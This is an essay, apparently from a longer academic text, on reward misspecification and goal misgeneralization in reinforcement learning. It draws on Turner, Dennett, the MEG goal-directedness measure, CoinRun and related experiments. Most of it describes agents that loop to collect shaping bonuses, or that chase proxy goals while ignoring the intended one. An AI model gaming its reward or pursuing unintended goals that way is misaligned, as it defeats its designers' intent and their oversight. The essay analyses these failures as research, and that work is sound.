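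A more recent case from the survey, which Whidden described in 2024, raises the same doubt. His agent played Pokémon Red and earned a reward whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. It left the starting room as intended but stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Whidden says that this satisfied the objective better than travelling on. Staying was easier, but the rest of the game would also have supplied new screens, so staying may not have earned more in the long run. He raised the novelty threshold so that the animations no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This fix removes the loop's reward, so it would work whether the loop was optimal or merely easy to find.

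### How people design rewards

Experienced people often write rewards whose optimal policy is a loop. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The agent's true score was the number of steps it spent not hungry.

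Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to find the best policy for each participant's reward, so that no failure could be blamed on the learning algorithm. A reward passed if its best policy achieved the highest possible true score wherever the food and water were. Sixteen of the 30 rewards, or 53%, failed. Most of the failures appeared only in harder layouts, and 25 of the 30 rewards passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners. As with the boat, whether a reward produced a loop could depend on the layout.

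One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink for ever, although they look sensible as a ranking of the four conditions. A hungry agent by the water collects 0.3 on most steps, but if it goes to the food, it risks getting thirsty again and having a long walk back at −1 per step. While 83% of participants chose rewards by weighing how good each condition was, only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues regard this as the main cause of the invalid rewards. Nearly all participants (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

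The study also shows that a reward can fail because of the learning algorithm. One set of rewards had the right optimal policy, at least in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues trained agents on it with DDQN, a deep-learning relative of Q-learning, and with A2C, a policy-gradient method. Over 5,000 training episodes, the DDQN agents spent an average of 232,055 steps not hungry and the A2C agents only 107. The gap was smaller but still large in 30 further runs, at about 139,000 steps against 15,000, so someone who had tried only A2C might well have blamed the reward.

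Trial and error makes this mistake more likely, because the designer judges a reward by how one learner behaves with it. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did substantially better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted. The study covers one small task, but Knox and colleagues found similar habits in published research on self-driving cars. In all eight papers for which they had details of the reward's design, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

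Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. A designer should check for loopholes and unsafe shaping, and ask whether the reward function ranks outcomes as people would, how much risk it leads the agent to take, and whether it omits anything important or counts anything twice. The last two checks are for trial-and-error design and incomplete descriptions of the problem. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on autonomous driving and judged that 13 used shaping, for example to keep the car in the middle of its lane. For nine papers, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to the car that crashed.

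They found no blatant loops in these papers, perhaps because the researchers had noticed any loops during trial and error and adjusted the reward to remove them. But of the eight papers with shaping that they examined closely, only three reported the return that the trained cars achieved. Without the return, a reader can't easily tell whether a car that often crashes has learned badly or has learned what its reward favours.

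## Is it right to say that the agent itself pursues the return?

When a loop is the best policy for the given reward, the objection to saying that the agent "abandoned the intended goal" is that it was maximizing its return all along. The further claim that the agent wants the return needs separate support, because it also attributes a goal to the agent.

### Optimal without trying

A policy can be optimal no matter how it came about. Suppose a toy bicycle with jammed handlebars happens to follow the loop in the worked example. At γ = 0.99 it behaves exactly as the optimal policy would, although it has never learned anything and has no table. An agent can also want something without acting optimally, as a bad chess player can want very much to win.

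Every policy is also optimal for some reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. For any fixed policy, we can also write a reward that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, which makes it the only optimal policy. Both the circling agent and the jammed toy are therefore optimal for infinitely many rewards.

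The obvious reason to single out the given reward is that the agent, unlike the toy, learned from it. Whether this shows that the agent itself pursues the return depends on how learning from a reward changes an agent.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward shapes an agent's behaviour and needn't be what the agent aims at. He argued that most people in the field mistakenly think a well-trained agent aims at reward, as he had himself even after a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

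One of his examples is going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends." Since these thoughts aren't about reward, strengthening them doesn't turn you into someone who seeks reward. It might have if you had gone out thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

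Turner also imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot later discovers what the button does. Turner asks why it would try to seize the button, when training has strengthened its habits of spotting and picking up trash and none of those habits involved the button.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. In the reward loop, the bonus always comes with certain moves on certain stretches of road, so training favours a habit of making those moves as much as a desire for the bonus.

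He also denies that a reward expresses how good an outcome is. His main counterexample is shaping, which designers use only to help the agent learn.

The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. He is asking about non-tabular agents. Convergence theorems guarantee that some learners will find an optimal policy if they keep trying every action in every state. If people learned like that, he says, they would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents can't explore so thoroughly, because trying everything once would soon kill them, but a tabular agent on a short simulated road can. Turner also exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. In 2023 he added a note that the post is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. A model-free learner only adjusts its value estimates or its policy, without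 predicting what its actions will lead to.

He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward internally. A tabular agent that has learned the correct values would make that choice wherever it came up, so by this definition it is a reward optimizer. But the definition covers only what the agent chooses, and "wants the return" also suggests something about why the agent chooses it.

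### When the reward changes

We can test that suggestion by changing the reward after training. Suppose the designer removes the bonuses after the agent has learned to circle at γ = 0.99. Circling now earns nothing, while going to the goal still earns 10. If the agent has stopped learning, it will circle forever, because its table still has 50.50 for the loop and 12.77 for the direct route.

If the agent is still learning, each pass lowers the loop's entry. With a learning rate of 0.5, and treating a pass as a single move, the entry falls by about 2% each time. The agent makes 70 more unrewarded passes before the entry drops below 12.77, and then goes to the goal. An agent that planned its route would leave the loop as soon as it knew about the change. Psychologists use a similar test on animals to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions.

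The main replies to Turner concern agents that do plan. The Go program AlphaGo looks ahead through moves, favouring those with the best estimated results and giving extra weight to those it hasn't explored much. In Go, the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. "It pursues the reward" is therefore a fair description of AlphaGo's calculation before each move, although the calculation relies on estimates of the reward that may be wrong.

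Model-free training can also produce an agent that responds to changes in reward. Suppose a network chooses repeatedly between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the network has no memory and has been trained to pull the left lever, it will keep pulling that lever after the experimenter moves the reward to the right one, unless it gets more training. A network that remembers its recent choices and rewards can learn to switch after a few unrewarded pulls, and it will then do so even with its weights fixed. The same model-free algorithm can train both networks, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone whether the trained agent pursues reward.

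The second network can follow the reward because reward is one of its inputs. A tabular agent uses reward to update its table, but reward isn't part of the state it looks up there, so reward has no effect on the agent once learning stops.

The tabular agent is therefore an intermediate case. Its table contains estimates of the return, and it takes the action with the highest estimate, so we have more reason to say that it pursues the return than if it stored only how often to take each action. But it can't use information that its estimates are out of date. An early commenter on Turner's post agrees that learned policies are "probably not purely described as optimizing anything", but doubts the particular departures from optimization that Turner describes.

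The people who build learning algorithms do want high returns. They judge an algorithm by the return its agents achieve, the data and computing power it needs, and the range of tasks it can handle. In the boat race, the designer wanted the agent to finish the course, while the inventors of the algorithm wanted agents that score highly on whatever reward they are given. Saying that the boat abandoned the race attributes the designer's goal to it, and saying that it wants points may just attribute the inventors' goal to it.

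### The intentional stance

Perhaps "it pursues the return" is only a way of predicting what the agent will do. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer:

- From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the exact state of the machine.
- From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as designed and follow its program.
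- From the intentional stance, we treat the machine as a rational agent with certain information and goals, and work out its best move.

Predicting a chess computer's moves from its physical state would work in principle but is too laborious. By 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from their design, so an opponent had to treat the computer as a rational agent trying to win and work out which move would best serve that goal.

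Dennett thought it misplaced to worry about whether such a computer really has beliefs and desires. Calling it an intentional system meant only that someone could explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that anything this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

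The 1981 paper explains how to apply the strategy. We decide to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If we take the circling agent's purpose from its designer, the prediction is wrong at γ = 0.99, because an agent that wanted to reach the destination and knew the way would go there. If we say that it wants the given return, the prediction is right at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95.

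But the design stance predicts the agent's behavior even better. Anyone can read the few numbers in the agent's table and see what it will do. We can also use the table and the update rule to predict the 70 passes the agent wastes after the designer withdraws the bonuses. To predict them from the intentional stance, we would have to add that the agent still believes it will get the bonuses. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for cases where the physical and design stances are impractical, but the design stance is practical here.

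The intentional stance also applies very widely. Dennett uses it on thermostats, and quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. Bennett sets a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. His unity condition requires a goal to bring together behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A thermostat fails because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A tabular agent does little better, since the rule "choose the highest entry" explains all its choices.

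The return explains more when we compare different learners. A tabular learner, a policy-gradient network and a planner work in different ways, but if they learn well, all three will circle at γ = 0.99 and go to the goal at γ = 0.95. The return they were given explains this shared behavior, which no single mechanism does.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it optimizes some utility function than by guessing at random.

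To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider every level of success at U, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies choose option d with a probability proportional to

exp(β × U(d))

The number β (beta) represents how reliably the imagined agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at very high values it always picks the best. If β is negative, it tends to pick the worst. The score uses whichever β predicts the real system's policy π best. If there are n options,

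MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β(d) is the probability that the imagined agent gives to the decision d, and E is the average over the decisions that the real system makes.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best β makes the imagined agent do the same. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling U or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score.

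We can apply this to the circling agent at γ = 0.99 by treating its behaviour as a single choice between circling for ever and going to the goal. It always circles, so its score is 0.69 if U is the given return. Its score is also 0.69 if U is the task return, because β can be negative. The measure therefore includes the hypothesis that the agent is trying to avoid the goal, which predicts endless circling perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that the worst possible policy for U scores as highly as the best, and they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random.

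We can also separate the two rewards by varying the situation. Suppose the bonuses are available in only half the episodes, and a lamp at the decision point shows whether they are available. The agent learns separate entries for the two cases. It circles when there are bonuses and goes to the goal when there are none, because the goal is then worth 9.80 and the loop is worth nothing.

Under the task return, going to the goal is better by 9.80 in both cases, so the imagined agent must favour the same option in both. The real agent chooses each option half the time, and no value of β predicts its choices better than chance. Under the given return, the best option changes with the lamp, exactly as the agent's behaviour does.

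| Utility function U | Bonuses in every episode | Same, with the sign added | Bonuses in half the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task return | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Given return | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A high score for the given return doesn't rule out other goals that predict the agent's behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through certain other variables, the system scores at least as highly for those variables as for the target, provided that we allow any utility function over each. The circling agent's choices affect its return only through where it goes. If we include the lamp among the variables, "it heads for these places when the lamp shows bonuses" must therefore score at least as well as "it pursues the return".

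In one of their experiments, a narrower goal predicted the agent's behavior better than its actual reward did. They used a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along one edge and a strong wind, and calculated the best policy as they widened the goal from one square to four. The policy's score for the real reward fell, because more policies do well when the goal is wider, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well.

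### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about get the same score. If there is cheese, we still have to decide whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or relief from hunger. They see no general way to tell such goals apart without defining each one so precisely that the method is hard to use outside toy examples.

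Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other. MEG requires a causal diagram without cycles, but here each mouse's decision depends on the other's. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but this requires extra assumptions and calculations that grow exponentially. They conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not a property of the system.

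MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this. They say MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer directly to the policy's own actions. A low score may also just mean that the researcher has measured the wrong things.

But the fit between a model and a system can still be a matter of fact. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Dennett made a similar reply in *The intentional stance*. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. If the Martians never thought of us as having beliefs and desires, he argued, they would miss patterns in our behaviour that are "perfectly objective", even though only someone who takes the intentional stance can describe them.

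In the lamp example, anyone who scores the two returns on the same choices will get 0 and 0.69. There is a goal to reach, the designer has specified both rewards exactly, and there is only one agent, so the objections about missing cheese, vague goals and interacting mice don't apply. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly and keep to suitable settings, and a short road with one agent is surely suitable.

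### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Its basic difficulty is that many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose we train one agent in the worked example on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus potential-based shaping. Both go to the goal. If they occasionally choose the worse option, and do so more often when the options are close in value, they will still make the same mistakes equally often, because potential-based shaping doesn't change the gap in value between the options. So we can't tell the agents apart by their mistakes either.

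In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's reward from unlimited data on its behaviour. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour in one environment is compatible with every reward that makes the same actions optimal. If it makes graded mistakes of the kind just described, its behaviour also reveals how much better one action is than another. Even then, an observer can't detect potential-based shaping or any change to the rewards that leaves the average reward for each action the same.

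Bennett and Dennett agree that when no evidence could decide between two beliefs we might attribute to an animal, there is no hidden fact about which one the animal has. If the same is true of goals, we can know from the training records which of the two agents received shaping reward and still be wrong to think their goals differ.

Observing the agent in other environments can remove some of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or another square, y, is also rewarding but less so. Another maze can show that the agent values y. In a third, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 away. If the agent stays where it ends up and its discount factor is 0.8, the value in their simulations, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

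An experimenter who could redesign the environment at will would need surprisingly few trials to infer an agent's rewards. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once, and each trial halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states, 24 trials would be enough to estimate each reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the lowest and highest. By contrast, in simulations with mazes of 100 squares and rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

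*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which a reward can be identified, up to a constant, by observing two or more experts who maximize it in sufficiently different environments. Amin and Singh's method also leaves the reward's scale and zero point undetermined, but neither affects behaviour. They assume that reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, which excludes most potential-based shaping. If reward can depend on the whole move, changing the maze cannot reveal such shaping, because it leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment with the same discount factor.

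The circling agent raises the same problem, because at γ = 0.99 it would also circle if it received only the bonuses and nothing for arriving. To tell the two rewards apart, we could block the loop and offer a detour that leads three steps away from the goal, then five steps back towards it, and ends at a wall one step short. The detour is worth 4.76 under both rewards. The direct route is worth 2.97 with the bonuses alone and 12.77 under the given reward, so an agent that maximizes only the bonuses would take the detour, and one that maximizes the given reward would go to the goal.

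However, all these methods assume that the agent has a reward of its own and acts optimally for it in each new environment. A tabular agent has no useful entries for roads it has never seen. If it can't learn, we can't infer its reward from its behaviour there. If it can learn, it will learn from the rewards the experimenter gives it on the new road, so the detour test would only show which reward the experimenter was using. The agent doesn't take a goal with it from one road to the next. It makes more sense to ask about the goal of a trained network that can act in new situations without further training.

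### How much the objection needs

Someone can object to "the agent abandoned the intended goal" by showing that the given reward predicts the agent's behaviour better than the designer's goal does. They don't have to show that the agent wants the return. In the worked example, the given reward correctly predicts what a well-trained agent does at both discount factors, while the designer's goal gives the wrong prediction at γ = 0.99.

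This comparison involves only two candidates, so its result holds even if a third, such as a habit of making certain moves, predicts equally well. It also holds if adding potential-based shaping to the given reward would leave every prediction the same. The result stands even if Turner is right that reward isn't what agents aim at, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the model.

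The comparison works only if the agent has learned well. If an agent circles at γ = 0.95 because it has never tried the direct route, we couldn't predict its behavior from either the given reward or the designer's goal. The same is true of the agent that keeps circling after the designer withdraws the bonuses, and possibly of Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. We can still say that these agents circle because circling earned them reward during training, without attributing any goal to them.

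## When does a network that generalizes make the description apt?

A neural network can act on roads it has never seen. It computes a score for each action from its input, such as the pixels on a screen, and uses the same weights in every state. Training in one state therefore changes what the network does in others, including states it never saw in training. A tabular agent has learned nothing that applies to a new road, but we can put a trained network on one, keep its weights fixed and see where it goes.

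The training reward doesn't determine where a network will head on a new road. A network trained with a bonus for progress might head for the destination, for whatever looks like progress, or for something that merely appeared alongside both in training.

Suppose that on every training road a flag marks the destination, and the flag always stands at the right-hand end. A very simple network goes right if the following score is positive and left if it is negative:

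score = 0.5uf + v

Here f is 1 if the flag is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, u and v are the weights, and the 0.5 is there because the flag is small and hard to see. In training, f is always 1. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so v grows twice as fast as u. If both start at 0 and training raises the score to 1, the weights end at u = 0.4 and v = 0.8. When the flag is at the left-hand end, the score is then −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the network still goes right, away from the flag.

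If the flag had been the more conspicuous cue, with the 0.5 in front of v instead of u, the score would have been −0.6 and the network would have gone to the flag. The two networks behave identically in training, so they earn the same reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first clear cases of this in deep networks. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else is rewarded or penalized. They trained a network on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The network received only the screen as input, not its reward.

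Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training.

When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents missed it much less often, and a larger share reduced misses further. Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Agents that had only seen the coin at the far right hit the visible coin slightly more often than that, so they may have been weakly drawn to it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal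 Misgeneralization* (2022) and found almost no such effect. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. In their version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that collected them anywhere.

The bicycle agent circled because its badly chosen reward paid for circling, whereas the CoinRun agent learned behaviour that departed from a correct reward. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they build into the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. The bicycle's design objective differed from the ideal one, while the CoinRun agent's revealed objective differed from its design objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both gaps can occur at once. A designer can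 choose a bad bonus, and the network can then learn something that doesn't match the bonus either.

On the test levels, the CoinRun agent runs past a coin worth 10 to a place worth nothing, so it is not maximizing the return it was given. It is therefore fair to say that the agent heads for the end of the level instead of the coin. But it can have abandoned the coin only if the coin once guided it, and the evidence suggests that the coin never did.

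These experiments used PPO, which trains an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to estimate the return. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest at the end of the level. So the agent fails the guidance condition, even though it had information about the coin on the screen.

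The actor and the critic also learned different things. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. We would describe the agent's goal as "move right" if we went by the actor's actions and as "be at the wall" if we went by the critic's estimates. This mismatch can't arise with a Q-table, because the agent chooses its actions by reading off the estimates.

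### When a means becomes an end

In two other experiments, networks learned to treat an unrewarded means as an end. In one, Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests, an agent in a maze collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it already held.

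Shah and colleagues found something similar with an agent that earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned nothing. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake.

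These agents resemble the one in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, which stays at the instrumental goal. But that agent stays because its reward mistakenly includes some of the value of being there, so its behaviour is optimal for the reward given. The rewards for chests and apples contained no such error. A designer who sees an agent collecting useless keys can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a bonus for keys or the way the network generalized caused it.

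### Definitions that look only at behaviour

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the agent as aiming at some goal, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule for responding to its observations. Under this definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if the first explanation fits better and the agent gets low reward. They tested the comparison in a small grid, on paths of known types. The goal explanation fitted much better for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and slightly worse for one that wandered at random until it came across a memorized path. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues don't formally define low reward.

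Shah and colleagues count behaviour as goal misgeneralization only if it fits some other goal and not the intended one, and the system is capable of achieving the intended goal. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little extra training or prompting would enable it to achieve that goal. This capability requirement is close to the ability condition for abandoning a goal, and it excludes systems that just break. But the definition explicitly doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, so it doesn't cover the information and guidance conditions.

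In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, was penalized repeatedly and did far worse than if it had moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability rather than a misgeneralized goal.

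The agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had information that it was going wrong. This didn't change its course, much as the lamp at the decision point made no difference to the tabular agent. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent pursued the goal of following its partner. But it didn't overrule the goal of visiting the spheres in the right order, because nothing suggests that this goal influenced it separately from following its partner.

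The sphere agent is more informative than most examples because nobody designed its set-up to produce this failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to produce it, so we can't use those to estimate how common goal misgeneralization is.

### How many exceptions are enough?

Rare exceptions may not correct a network, because ignoring them barely lowers its average return. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels, and the return on each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.01 of the average return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If training stops within some margin of the best average return, and the exceptions are no more frequent than that margin, training may end with an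 agent that pursues the wrong goal whenever it conflicts with the intended one.

They then varied the share of exceptions in three grid environments. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, agents given ordinary training ignored the cheese unless at least about 10% of training levels had it elsewhere. A version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. About 1% was enough when a dish usually marked the cheese's position. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not always enough.

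Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that select training levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods train it on more of these levels. In the corner maze, all of the methods worked even when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels.

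This remedy relies on having the right reward, as they acknowledge. With the one-sided bonus at γ = 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the goal has high regret because it could have earned more by circling. Selecting levels by regret would then train the agent to circle more reliably.

### A test for networks trained with bonuses

We can test a network trained with a shaping reward in much the same way. Suppose it has trained on many roads, with a flag at each destination and a bonus for each step towards it. We then stop its learning and change one thing at a time.

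The obvious change is to remove the bonuses, but this works only if the network can perceive its rewards or some sign of them. Otherwise its input stays the same, so its behaviour does too, whatever its goal. The other two changes are to move the destination and to break the link between making progress and arriving.

| Change | What the network does | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bonuses (and the network can tell) | Leaves the loop for the destination | Reward guides it |
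| | Keeps circling | It has a habit, or the loop itself attracts it |
| Move the destination | Goes to the new destination | The destination guides it |
| | Circles near the new destination | Approaching the destination guides it |
| | Goes where the destination used to be | A location guides it |
| | Gets stuck or wanders about | It lacks the ability |
| Break the link between progress and arrival | Keeps making progress without arriving | Progress guides it |
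| | Arrives, with less progress than it could have made | Arriving guides it |

For the last test, suppose γ is 0.95 and the goal is four steps away. Going straight there is worth 12.28 under the given reward, and the loop from the worked example is worth 10.51, so a well-trained network goes to the goal. We can't tell whether arriving or the given return guides it, because both lead to the same route. Now add a slide that carries the agent from one step short of the goal back to the start in a single step. The agent can take three steps forward, earning 1 for each, go down the slide and begin again. This loop is worth 15.38.

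A network that keeps using the slide behaves as though it wants the bonuses. If it goes to the goal instead, it has misgeneralized, because it gets less return than it could under the reward it was trained on. But that reward was bad, and the network now does exactly what the designer wanted.

One road wouldn't be enough to establish this, because a network that simply steps towards the flag would also reach the goal. We would need another road where the only way to the goal first leads away from it. The network would also need to have learned what slides do, perhaps from training roads where they don't create a rewarding loop.

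None of the experiments discussed here applied the full test to a network that had learned a reward loop. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a partial example, in which an agent had to pick up an axe and use it to hunt a deer. Its shaping reward depended on its distance from both. In validation environments, the agent went to the axe and then to the deer, but didn't interact with either. This fits an agent guided by approaching things. But the behaviour may also have earned a good return under the shaping reward, so the example doesn't separate what the network learned from what its reward favoured.

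### What earlier training leaves behind

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides better evidence about what remains after a designer changes the reward. Brown and Young trained 108 networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then gave 96 of the networks a second stage of training, usually with a different object as the goal. Finally, they tested each network, without further training, in new mazes containing two objects. The tests covered all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

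The networks' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used a single score for each object to predict which of two objects a network would choose more often, and they were right for about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for colours and shapes that weren't part of the second goal.

In their model of these results, as in the flag example, training on a goal raises the value of its features, and conspicuous features gain more. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The second stage contained none of the first-stage objects, so it did little to lower the value of features that only those objects had. Like a Q-table, which keeps its old entries for states the agent no longer visits, these networks kept their old preferences, but they also applied them in mazes they had never seen.

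If bonuses work the same way, a designer who withdraws them late in training may still end up with a network that seeks progress on new roads. This is only a guess, because Brown and Young changed the goal object, not a shaping reward. They also used a single kind of network and one training run for each sequence of goals.

Brown and Young's networks come closer than the CoinRun agent to overruling a goal. Suppose a network gives a score of 2 to its second-stage object, 1 to its first-stage object and 0 to an unfamiliar one. In their model, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring object is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the gap between the scores. This network would choose the first-stage object over the unfamiliar one 73% of the time, and the second-stage object over the first-stage one equally often. The first goal therefore still guides the network when the second-stage object is absent,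 but usually loses when that object is present. If the network can reach both objects, it meets all four conditions, and "overrules the first goal" would be an apt description. If the first-stage object once attracted a network in new mazes and no longer did, it would even be apt to say that the network had dropped the first goal.

### Looking for goals inside the network

Behaviour in a limited number of tests will always fit more than one goal, so researchers have also looked inside networks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broad notion of an internally represented goal, which includes a learned reward model that a network plans with and any other learned representation that plays a similar role. Even a model-free network could therefore have such a goal.

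Abel and Ho (2026) offer a possible account of that role in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that a goal guides behaviour rationally and combines with other representations, including new knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Psychologists use this property to test for habits in animals. After they move the water in a maze, a rat acting on a goal soon stops going to the old place, with hardly any new training. Abel and Ho don't offer these two properties as a strict definition, but by this standard, the tabular agent that needs 70 unrewarded passes to leave its loop looks much more like it is acting from habit than pursuing a goal.

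They also treat rewards as a language for expressing goals, in which two rewards express the same goal if they rank behaviours in the same way. Potential-based shaping changes the reward but preserves this ranking, while other bonuses can change it. We can use this account to work out which goal a reward expresses, but not whether a network trained on that reward has learned the same goal.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied model-free agents with memory in a simulated world where they had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agents saw only a small area around them, and their reward depended on keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. In new arenas, with their weights fixed, they first explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. They tended to choose patches where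 they had eaten less often and to avoid those where they had met more predators.

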